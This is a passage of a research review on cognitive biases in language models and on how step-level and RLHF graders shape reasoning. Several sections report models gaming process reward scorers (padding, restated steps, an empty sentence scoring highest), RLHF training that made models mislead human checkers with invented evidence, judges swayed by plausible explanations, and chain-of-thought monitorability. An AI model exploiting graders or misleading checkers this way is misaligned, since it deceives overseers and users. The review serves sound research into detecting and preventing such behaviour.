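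The agents responded strongly to what they were told about their user. Expert recommendations had almost no influence if the user didn't trust experts, but the agents followed them almost every time if the user valued them highly. People also shift towards the views of an audience when they know what those views are, but a shopping assistant is supposed to do what its customer wants, so the agents' response isn't evidence of justifiability bias.

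*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports a finding that looks more like justifiability bias. Shopping agents given a value to follow, such as frugality, often stopped searching once they found a product they could rationalise under that value. This resembles Montgomery's account of how people decide. But the agents also tended to finish tasks in as few steps as possible, so they may have stopped early only to save steps.

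### The special treat

People often want an excuse before they buy a luxury. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether giving models such an excuse would change their choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. In one version of the prompt, the buyer had recently earned a small reward and felt the purchase was a reasonable treat. In the other, it was an ordinary, practical purchase with no special reason behind it.

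Across 12 models, the treat wording raised the rate of premium choices by 248% over the practical wording, enough to take a rate of 20% to about 70%. This was the largest effect among the study's five kinds of cue. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account, for example, raised the rate by 36%.

But the models didn't seem to depend on luxury cues to justify choosing the premium version. When the prompt said only that the buyer needed the product, the premium rate was on average much closer to the rate with luxury cues than to the rate with practical ones. Most of the gap therefore came from practical cues making models less likely to choose the premium version. The cues also give information about the buyer. Someone who wants a treat probably does care more about quality, and a human shop assistant would take that into account too.

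Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models reached these choices in the way a theory of human choice predicts. The theory values a product as

value = a × quality − b × price,

where a luxury cue should raise the weight on quality and lower the weight on price. They estimated both weights for ten models by varying the prices and descriptions. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue shifted both weights in the predicted directions, and 12% shifted both the opposite way. Models can thus make the same choices as people without weighing the options as people do, so a decoy effect in a model is weak evidence that the model is looking for a justification.

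### More reasoning, different influences

Halimeh and colleagues compared agents with reasoning switched off to agents with reasoning set to high. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models, through a simulated grocery shop with two products in each of six categories. In some runs, the shop had already selected one of the two products, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Each product was favoured equally often, so if this had no influence, agents should choose the favoured product half the time.

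| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents less likely to keep the preselected product but more likely to choose the one with a customer satisfaction label, though the effects varied widely between models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the share keeping the preselected product from 84% to 48%, at which point preselection had no effect. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share choosing the labeled product from 91% to 99%.

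This is what we would expect if reasoning makes a model rely more on reasons it can state. "Customers prefer it" is a good reason to buy a brand of pasta, at least if the label is true, while "it was already ticked" is a poor one. The agents had little information beyond the label, a picture and a short description, so following the label may have been sensible. Decoys would be a better test, because the comparison with a decoy sounds like a reason but gives no information about the real alternative.

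Other studies also found that reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, it increased the influence of the cues on two of four Qwen models and reduced it on none. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, found that models asked to reason step by step made different choices but were still sensitive to how the options were presented. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on six biases, including the sunk cost fallacy, and the reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families. One bias, the pull of an arbitrary number on a model's answer, did weaken when the model had to restate the number before answering.

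### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant text affects models too, though mostly in ways that differ from the dilution effect. *Sorting through the noise* (2021) found that a single distracting word related to a wrong answer could shift pretrained models' predictions dramatically. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, much as a warning helped accountable people in Tetlock's 1996 experiment.

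Those models are far weaker than current ones, and a wrong sum isn't the same as a prediction that has moved towards the middle.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how strongly a model supports an answer that the question already settles. An unrelated word such as "Computers" can lower a model's support for "Berlin" even though the information about Germany is still there. The model carries content from the irrelevant word to the point where it predicts the answer, and that content competes with the answer. Something like dilution can therefore happen without any attempt to look thorough.

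Nobody seems to have published a direct test, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model to predict Robert's grades from his study hours, with and without the detail about tennis, and tell it in half of the prompts that an interviewer will ask how it used the information.

### Where the effects could come from

Models may pick up decoy effects by imitating people, since pretraining text contains many human choices and the reasons people gave for them. This could happen before anyone grades the models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two pretrained models and measuring 32 biases. The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the models fell into groups, grouping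 by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, so even the pretraining groups were loose. The experiment also didn't vary rewards from human preferences, through which graders would influence a model.

The best evidence on such rewards is still the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, in which the later model's decoy scores were 11 and 16 points higher. But this is one pair of old models, and the increase is hard to separate from improvement in the ability to read the options.

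Prompt wording is another possible cause. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. Their answers fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, and more specific prompts reduced the bias by up to 14.9%. An apparent decoy effect could also come from the order or labels of the options, which is why Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders.

Researchers could separate these causes by training three copies of one instruction-tuned model for the same length of time. The first would be rewarded for solving unrelated arithmetic problems, the second for choices that people rate highly, and the third for choices and explanations that people rate highly as a pair. Researchers would then test each copy and the original pretrained model with many wordings and orders, making each option the target in turn.

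A decoy effect already present in the pretrained model would suggest imitation, and one that appeared or disappeared with the wording would suggest that the prompt caused it. If the second copy showed a larger effect than the first, rewards from human preferences would be responsible. Only a further increase in the third would suggest that grading explanations makes models favour defensible choices. Studies of finished models show that the effect exists, but they can't show whether grading explanations strengthens it, because they vary the options or the prompt and leave the grader out.

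Even an increase in the third copy wouldn't show whether the written comparison with the decoy caused the choice or merely accompanied it. Researchers could test this by deleting the comparison from the reasoning trace and letting the model continue from there. If the model still chose the target, the comparison probably didn't cause the choice.

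## What happens when models are trained on a score for each step

Step-level supervision can make reasoning sounder only if sound steps score higher than unsound ones. Developers produce the scores in three main ways, and none of them measures soundness alone.

### Where the scores come from

Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step, giving them the right final answer but no worked solution so as not to bias them towards one method. The instructions were to give a step a positive mark if it was correct, made progress and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A step with a calculation that was hard to verify was to get a negative mark, even if the step was correct. This may help keep the labels reliable, but the marks then reward justifiability as well as soundness.

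A computer can also score a step without anyone reading it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from the step in question:

step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

In the fraction problem whose answer is 14, one trace contains the wrong equation 5x = 6x − 7 instead of 5x = 6x − 14. Suppose the model continues from this step eight times and reaches 14 in three of them, either by correcting the error or by making a second one that cancels it. The wrong step then scores 0.375, while a correct step from which the model never reaches 14 scores 0. Looking convincing to a person doesn't raise a step's score. But the score measures how often this model reaches the right answer from that step, not whether the step follows from the ones before it. As Yang and colleagues point out, the score is still tied to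 the final answer.

A judge model can also mark the steps against a rubric, a written list of things to look for. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare right and wrong solutions to about 16,000 problems and write a rubric for each problem. Some items reward good practice, such as a clear structure, while others penalise known errors or give a bonus for extras such as cross-checking. A smaller model then judges which items a solution satisfies, and at which step. The reward depends on what the judge matches to the list, so the model being trained might also earn the bonus by announcing a cross-check without doing one.

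*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares scorers trained on labels from people, from a judge model and from continuations. The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding wrong steps, even though it had the least training data, and the one trained on continuation labels was the worst, even though it had the most.

### From step scores to a total

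Many training methods need a single score for the whole solution. The table applies four ways of combining step scores to some invented traces.

| Trace | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Error in the third step | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Same error, then five restatements | as above, then 0.98 five times | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
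| One empty opening sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Taking the last score hides the error in the second trace. This method makes sense only if the scorer lowers every score after a mistake, as it should when each score estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. The Skywork scorers, a family of open process reward models, work this way. Qwen's scorer is meant to flag the first wrong step, so its lowest score is the natural total.

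Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step catches the error, but it also favours writing fewer steps, because an extra step can't raise the lowest score and may reduce it. Multiplying the step scores has the same drawback.

Averaging can reward padding. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding m steps with an average score of s to a trace of k steps with an average score of r changes the total by

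m / (k + m) × (s − r).

In the third trace, the five restatements raise the average by 5/10 × (0.98 − 0.78) = 0.10.

The empty sentence gets the highest total under every rule because it contains no error and none of the rules scores whether the trace solves the problem.

### The early case for step scores

Training on final answers can leave bad reasoning in place. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model trained this way had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

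To measure how common this is, Uesato and colleagues had people look for wrong steps in model solutions that reached the right answer. Their headline result is that the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. But the 14.0% comes from an earlier and much larger model, and the 3.4% comes from training with a scorer that had learned from final answers, not from step labels. Comparing their own models with each other is more informative. All the models in the table first learned from human-written solutions.

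| Further training | How they chose among 96 solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| On final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| None | Answer-trained scorer | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| None | Step-trained scorer | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| On the answer-trained scorer's scores | Same scorer | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| On the step-trained scorer's scores | Same scorer | 3.8% | 12.9% |

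Using a scorer to choose among finished solutions brought most of the improvement in reasoning. Also training on the step scores did not visibly improve it further, with an error rate of 3.8% against 3.5% without that training. These figures are rough, since the 3.8% becomes 0.5% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and 7.1% if one is enough.

Surprisingly, the scorer trained on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the kind of final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad behaviour there can help produce a good result. For instance, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

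Their training also lasted only five rounds. They kept the model from the round with the fewest wrong final answers, so they would probably have discarded one that had begun to exploit its scorer.

More recent estimates of hidden errors vary widely. When Xie, Zhao and colleagues had a judge model check a sample of solutions, it marked at least one step as wrong in half of those with the right answer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports low-quality reasoning behind only 66 of 996 right answers. Its measure depends on how many steps of a standard solution a trace covers, so it could give a low score to a sound but unusual method.

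Lightman and colleagues made the strongest early case for step labels. Their step-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 attempts at each question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. Step-trained scorers also did better in a smaller comparison where both kinds of scorer were trained on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues concluded that training on step labels is safer and more accurate, at least in mathematics.

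But choosing among finished solutions is a much weaker test of a scorer than training on its scores, because the scorer only has to detect the model's usual mistakes. Training can make the mistakes the scorer misses more common, as in the earlier example of two rounds of selection.

Differences between scorers can also be hidden when they are used to choose among finished solutions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the scorer trained on human labels was better at finding wrong steps than the one trained on a judge's labels, but when choosing solutions it averaged 64.9%, compared with 65.3% for the other.

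In the first phase of labelling by Lightman and colleagues, the model continued each solution from a step that a person had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which sounded reasonable but made slow progress. This was an early hint of what optimising for acceptable steps can do.

### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues ran the stronger test in March 2026. They began with the alterations mentioned earlier to solutions or their questions. The table gives the average change in score for five of these alterations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

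| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps reordered internally | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| An unjustified assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first two changes leave the reasoning intact, and they barely moved the scores. The other three should have lowered the scores sharply but often didn't. The averages also don't show how much the effect varied between solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues added an unjustified assumption, Qwen's score fell by almost the whole scale for some solutions and hardly at all for others.

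Two of these results need care. The paper's text describes Skywork as good at detecting an unrelated question and Qwen as poor at it, but the averages in its table show a larger drop for Qwen. Also, an added assumption doesn't always make a solution wrong. One example inserts "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", which does no harm if the solution never uses it.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, with a step scorer as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

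Researchers tested what the Skywork scorer was rewarding by having the trained model solve problems from the following year's competition, then rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions had an average score of 0.246, and the trained model's had 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained model's average to 0.472, which removed 43% of the 0.395 gain.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that rewording hardly affects scores, because a scorer can be insensitive to most changes of style and still have a few weaknesses that training exposes. The earlier test used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork scorer, whereas training reinforced whatever wording raised the score.

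The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, so it seems to have come from the mathematical content. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so most of that content was presumably wrong too. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed. An accountable student who reads meaning into Robert's tennis does something similar, although the model didn't need to consider an audience to do it.

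Training with Qwen's scorer produced the model mentioned earlier, which wrote only that it would solve the problem step by step. A response's total score was its lowest step score, so any mathematical claim after that sentence could lower the total.

### A small model and very hard problems

The low accuracy in these runs is weaker evidence against step scores than it seems, because the model could solve almost none of the problems before training and so rarely produced a sound solution for any scorer to reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same small model with rewards for final answers on easier problems, and it still solved none of the AIME problems they tested. Tiwari and colleagues also trained on a single year's competition, which made it easier for the model to settle on one trick, and they ran no comparison with rewards for final answers. Their experiment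 shows that a model can earn high step scores with worthless reasoning, but not that step scores do worse than the alternatives on problems the model can solve.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang made that comparison by training models of two sizes on school and competition problems. They used the Qwen scorer that had rewarded the empty sentence, and multiplied its step scores to get a total. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems.

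| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 39.8% | 61.7% |
| Step scores only | 14.2% | 61.0% |

Step scores alone badly damaged the small model even on these easier problems, so AIME's difficulty can't fully explain the damage. The larger model neither improved nor got worse, and nobody has established why. It may have written enough sound solutions from the start for those to get the highest scores, or it may have needed longer training to learn how to exploit the scoring.

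The scorer also mattered. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang replaced Qwen's scorer with Math-Shepherd, which they describe as weaker, training on step scores alone gave 36.2% on the same problems. So a scorer that judges ordinary solutions better can be worse to train on.

A developer can detect the damage fairly easily by keeping a second scorer out of training and comparing its scores with those of the scorer used in training. On a set of especially hard problems, solutions from the model trained on Qwen's step scores averaged 0.51 with Qwen's scorer but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd.

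### Restating, reordering and sounding sure

A stress test from June 2026 shows how much these weaknesses vary between scorers. Shihab and colleagues altered 4,687 traces in ways meant to leave the reasoning and the answer intact. They inserted steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added confident words such as "clearly". The table gives the share of traces whose score rose by more than a tenth.

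| Scorer | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

These percentages may overstate the problem, since even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. The alterations also weakened the correlation between scores and correctness, which is more worrying. For Math-Shepherd, reordering lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23. Confident words never lowered it by more than 0.02, so bluffing barely made these scorers less accurate. RLHFlow's scores look the most stable, but their correlation with correctness was only 0.10 before any alterations.

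The result for Qwen seems to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, who found that wordier steps left its scores almost unchanged. But Tiwari's team added words within existing steps, while Shihab and colleagues added whole steps. The two teams may also have combined the step scores differently. Extra steps can easily raise an average but are much less likely to raise the lowest score.

None of the simple defences that Shihab and colleagues tried worked well. Penalising length helped against restatement but not against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged. Looking for unusually high scores caught almost nothing, because the altered traces still scored within the normal range. The best defence took the lower of the scorer's score and a score from a general language model acting as a critic, but it detected only a modest share of the altered traces. The stress test didn't involve training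 a model against these scorers, so it doesn't show which weaknesses a model would learn to exploit.

Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, which found that step scorers often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of the causal structure of the reasoning. This would explain why removing the question barely lowered Qwen's scores, since a solution can be internally consistent and still answer a different question.

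### When rewarding steps helps

Step rewards have also produced clear gains in accuracy. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on primary-school problems. They used no learned scorer. A program compared each calculation with those in a reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for traces that ran much longer than the reference. They also tried mixtures,

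reward = λ × (share of steps that match) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0).

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 problems | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 |
| Answer only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 18 |

Rewarding only steps gave the most right answers and the fewest valid traces. The traces it produced were much longer than the reference solutions and often contained contradictions. The paper's abstract describes them as more valid than traces from training on answers alone, but its table shows the opposite. With 45 questions, the difference between 10 and 18 valid traces could be chance. The difference between 10 and 27 is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that even a small reward for the final answer can keep a trace coherent.

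But putting more weight on the answer didn't always help. With 10% of the weight on steps and 90% on the answer, accuracy dropped to 49.3%, below that of the model trained on answers alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but they ran each mixture only once, so the evidence is weak.

These gains also don't show that step rewards are necessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible solutions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, meaning that the extra data grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps. That could still be a lot of data for a long trace. The theorem is also about how well a model can learn to earn its reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the steps behind a right answer will be sound.

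### Letting right answers overrule the scorer

Many developers now train reasoning models by having a model write several solutions to a problem and rewarding each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If rewards depend only on final answers and every solution is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing eight times in a row.

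Agrawal, Liu and Huang use step scores only in this situation. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the final answers alone determine the reward. The crude method had reduced the small model to 14.2% on MATH-500, and adding this rule brought it back up to 39.6%. Their full method, which also gives each step its own reward, reached 41.6%, compared with 39.8% for training on final answers alone. For the larger model, the scores were 62.3% and 61.7%.

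The gate clearly prevents most of the damage. Using step scores helps less than the paper suggests. The paper reports average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains on six tests, and a few low starting scores inflate them. The models' average scores rose by about 3 and 1.6 percentage points.

The gate turns the scorer on for the hardest problems, where its scores match correctness least well. When every solution in a group is wrong, the model can only learn to prefer one wrong solution to another. But this may still be useful if the preferred one is nearly right, and once the model starts to succeed, it is trained on whether its final answer is correct instead.

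The full method could encourage padding, because it rewards each step with the sum of its score and all later scores in the trace. If the scores are positive, every extra step raises the rewards for the steps before it. Comparing solutions within a group cancels this out only if they all contain the same amount of padding.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward on every problem. They calculate an advantage from the final answer, then add a separate one based on how each step scored on the rubric. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 72.5% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% for an earlier method that gave the whole solution one rubric score.

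Training on whole-solution scores seems to have encouraged the model to write answers that look diligent. Phrases in which the model corrects itself rose from 0.9 per answer before training to 25.4 with whole-solution scores and 14.8 with separate scores for each step. The model got stuck in loops in 57% of answers before training, 48% after training on whole-solution scores, and 27% after training on step scores. The whole-solution rubric therefore didn't create the looping, although it may have changed its form.

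Xie, Zhao and colleagues go too far when they say that keeping the two parts separate removes the incentive to game the rubric. The rubric part still adds to the total, so a step that fools the judge raises the score. In their experiments, merging the two parts into one score lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Accuracy fell much further, to 56.8%, when they stopped comparing each step with the same step in other solutions, and the model ended up writing its answers as a single step.

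A developer can also keep updating the scorer as the model changes. Yang and colleagues describe a method called PRIME, which derives step rewards from final-answer labels and retrains the scorer on the model's latest solutions. A trick that produces wrong answers should then start to lose its reward. Lightman and colleagues also retrained their scorer between ten rounds of labelling, but when they tried repeated retraining in a smaller experiment, it was unstable and gave no better results.

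### Steps that a machine can check

All the learned scorers in these studies predict whether a step is right, but in a formal proof a program can check each step. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a simple example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, assumes B, repeats A from its first line and concludes that B implies A. Each line names the rule or earlier line that permits it, and a program can confirm that the rule applies.

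A proof that passes such a check is valid, even if it looks strange to a mathematician. The model can't gain by being persuasive, because a polished proof with a gap still fails. Justifiability to this grader is therefore the same as validity. People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to programs built from small, predefined operations. Each operation declares the types of its input and output, and the software checks every step against that declaration. The paper contrasts this with process reward models, which a model can game because they are learned. But these checks cover only what the declaration specifies. If an operation must return a date, the software can reject a name but may accept the wrong date.

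Most reasoning has no formal version, so researchers also use proof checkers to label training data for learned scorers. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which labels steps with the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean to train a scorer that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Such labels are more reliable than a judge model's and cheaper than an expert's.

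This scorer is still learned, though, so a model trained on its scores could find proofs that the scorer accepts but Lean would reject. Developers could test for this by translating some of the highest-scoring proofs into Lean throughout training. If fewer of them passed as the scores rose, the model would be learning to get high scores instead of proving theorems.

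## What happens when graders reward the reasoning they read

Many graders read a whole explanation and judge the answer it supports, without scoring each step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can then reward explanations that sound right, even when the answers are wrong.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

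The researchers trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that human reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 people to check the story answers and ten students to check the programs, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The checkers had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. The table compares their verdicts on the models' work before and after training.

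| Task and reward | Change in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to incorrect ones. The checkers put in at least as much effort on the trained models, using the full three minutes on the stories, as they had before training, and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

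The story model sometimes invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in three minutes, so the checkers had to rely partly on the argument. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote.

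When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The story the grader never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found a simpler reason why the story model learned to persuade: the reward models were never given the stories (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They scored each argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they couldn't determine whether it was true. The language model received only the opening of each story, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

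Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training on general preferences then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had left it at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cut stories don't fully explain the original result.

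The replicators reran only one of the original paper's three setups and didn't repeat its human study. The paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately shown only part of the story, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. But those judges had other help, and the paper didn't mention the restriction.

The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence of what happens when a grader can't check the facts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

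Other work supports the general risk but doesn't establish how large it is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how flawed human feedback can teach a model to agree with its user when the user is wrong. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a simulated listener's belief. In one set of games with a stubborn listener, the models' invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. This is an extreme case, because the reward didn't measure correctness at all.

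Judge models can fail the way human checkers do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against one judge could learn responses that also deceived judges not used in their training.

### Does seeing the reasoning help a judge?

Tu, Ni and Bi (*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, 2026) tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps other models assess its answers. A small model answered 500 factual questions and got 23% right. Other models then judged the answers with and without its reasoning traces. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted, calculated from the published results.

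| Judge | Wrong answers, no trace | Wrong answers, with trace | Right answers, no trace | Right answers, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Reading the trace made the weakest judge accept nearly every answer. It helped the stronger judges catch errors, but also made them reject more correct answers, perhaps because a correct answer can follow from a doubtful argument. The flaws in the small model's traces may also have been easy to spot. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge became more willing to accept the answers after reading the traces.

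Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into traces, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Four of these at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18%, while four at the end cut it only to 39%. So padding doesn't always raise acceptance. A remark about the Sun in an answer about Toyota shows that something has gone wrong, whereas a detail about Robert's tennis at least looks like part of a description of him.

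All these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that works through the problem itself might be harder to mislead.

### Plausible is enough

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that ordinary explanations influence judges as much as rhetoric does. They had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts, and varied only the explanation given with each answer. The finding suggests that developers can't fix the problem just by teaching judges to ignore rhetoric.

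| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and how rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked. Explanations that could have accompanied any answer made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from another question made them much stricter. So the judges responded to specific support for the answer in front of them, as a good judge should, but they often didn't check that support against the image.

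Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) from its general reluctance to accept them (c):

d′ = z(W) − z(R), c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. When calculated from the averages in the table, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tetlock and Mellers make the same distinction for intelligence analysts who raise the alarm on weaker evidence.

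Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the change.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But Luna showed the usual leniency toward wrong answers with explanations on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges or telling them to solve the problem first gave only limited protection.

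Features that have less to do with the reasoning also influence graders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges, and that reward models favour longer responses. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a model's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer who checked for bias by reading these explanations would find plausible reasons and miss the labels' influence.

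### Why some developers leave the trace ungraded

A developer can reward a model's answer without scoring its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares an unscored trace to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. The practical reason to leave the trace unscored is that it helps monitors, the people or models that try to predict or detect what a model does. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and answers.

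Graders prefer reasoning traces that read well, but a monitor also needs to see the parts a grader would mark down. OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that strong training pressure on traces can make them less revealing.

When no grader scores the reasoning trace, the trace still has to help the model reach an answer that earns a reward, so it will often contain the reasoning that matters. In two of its large training runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little. But two runs can't show what happens at a larger scale, and rewarding short traces can still lead the model to leave out steps that a monitor would need.

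A grader can influence a model's reasoning even when it scores only the answers, because the model can carry habits from its graded answers into its ungraded reasoning. Similarly, the students in Simonson's confidential group may have kept applying the standards of their usual judges.

### Grading by accident

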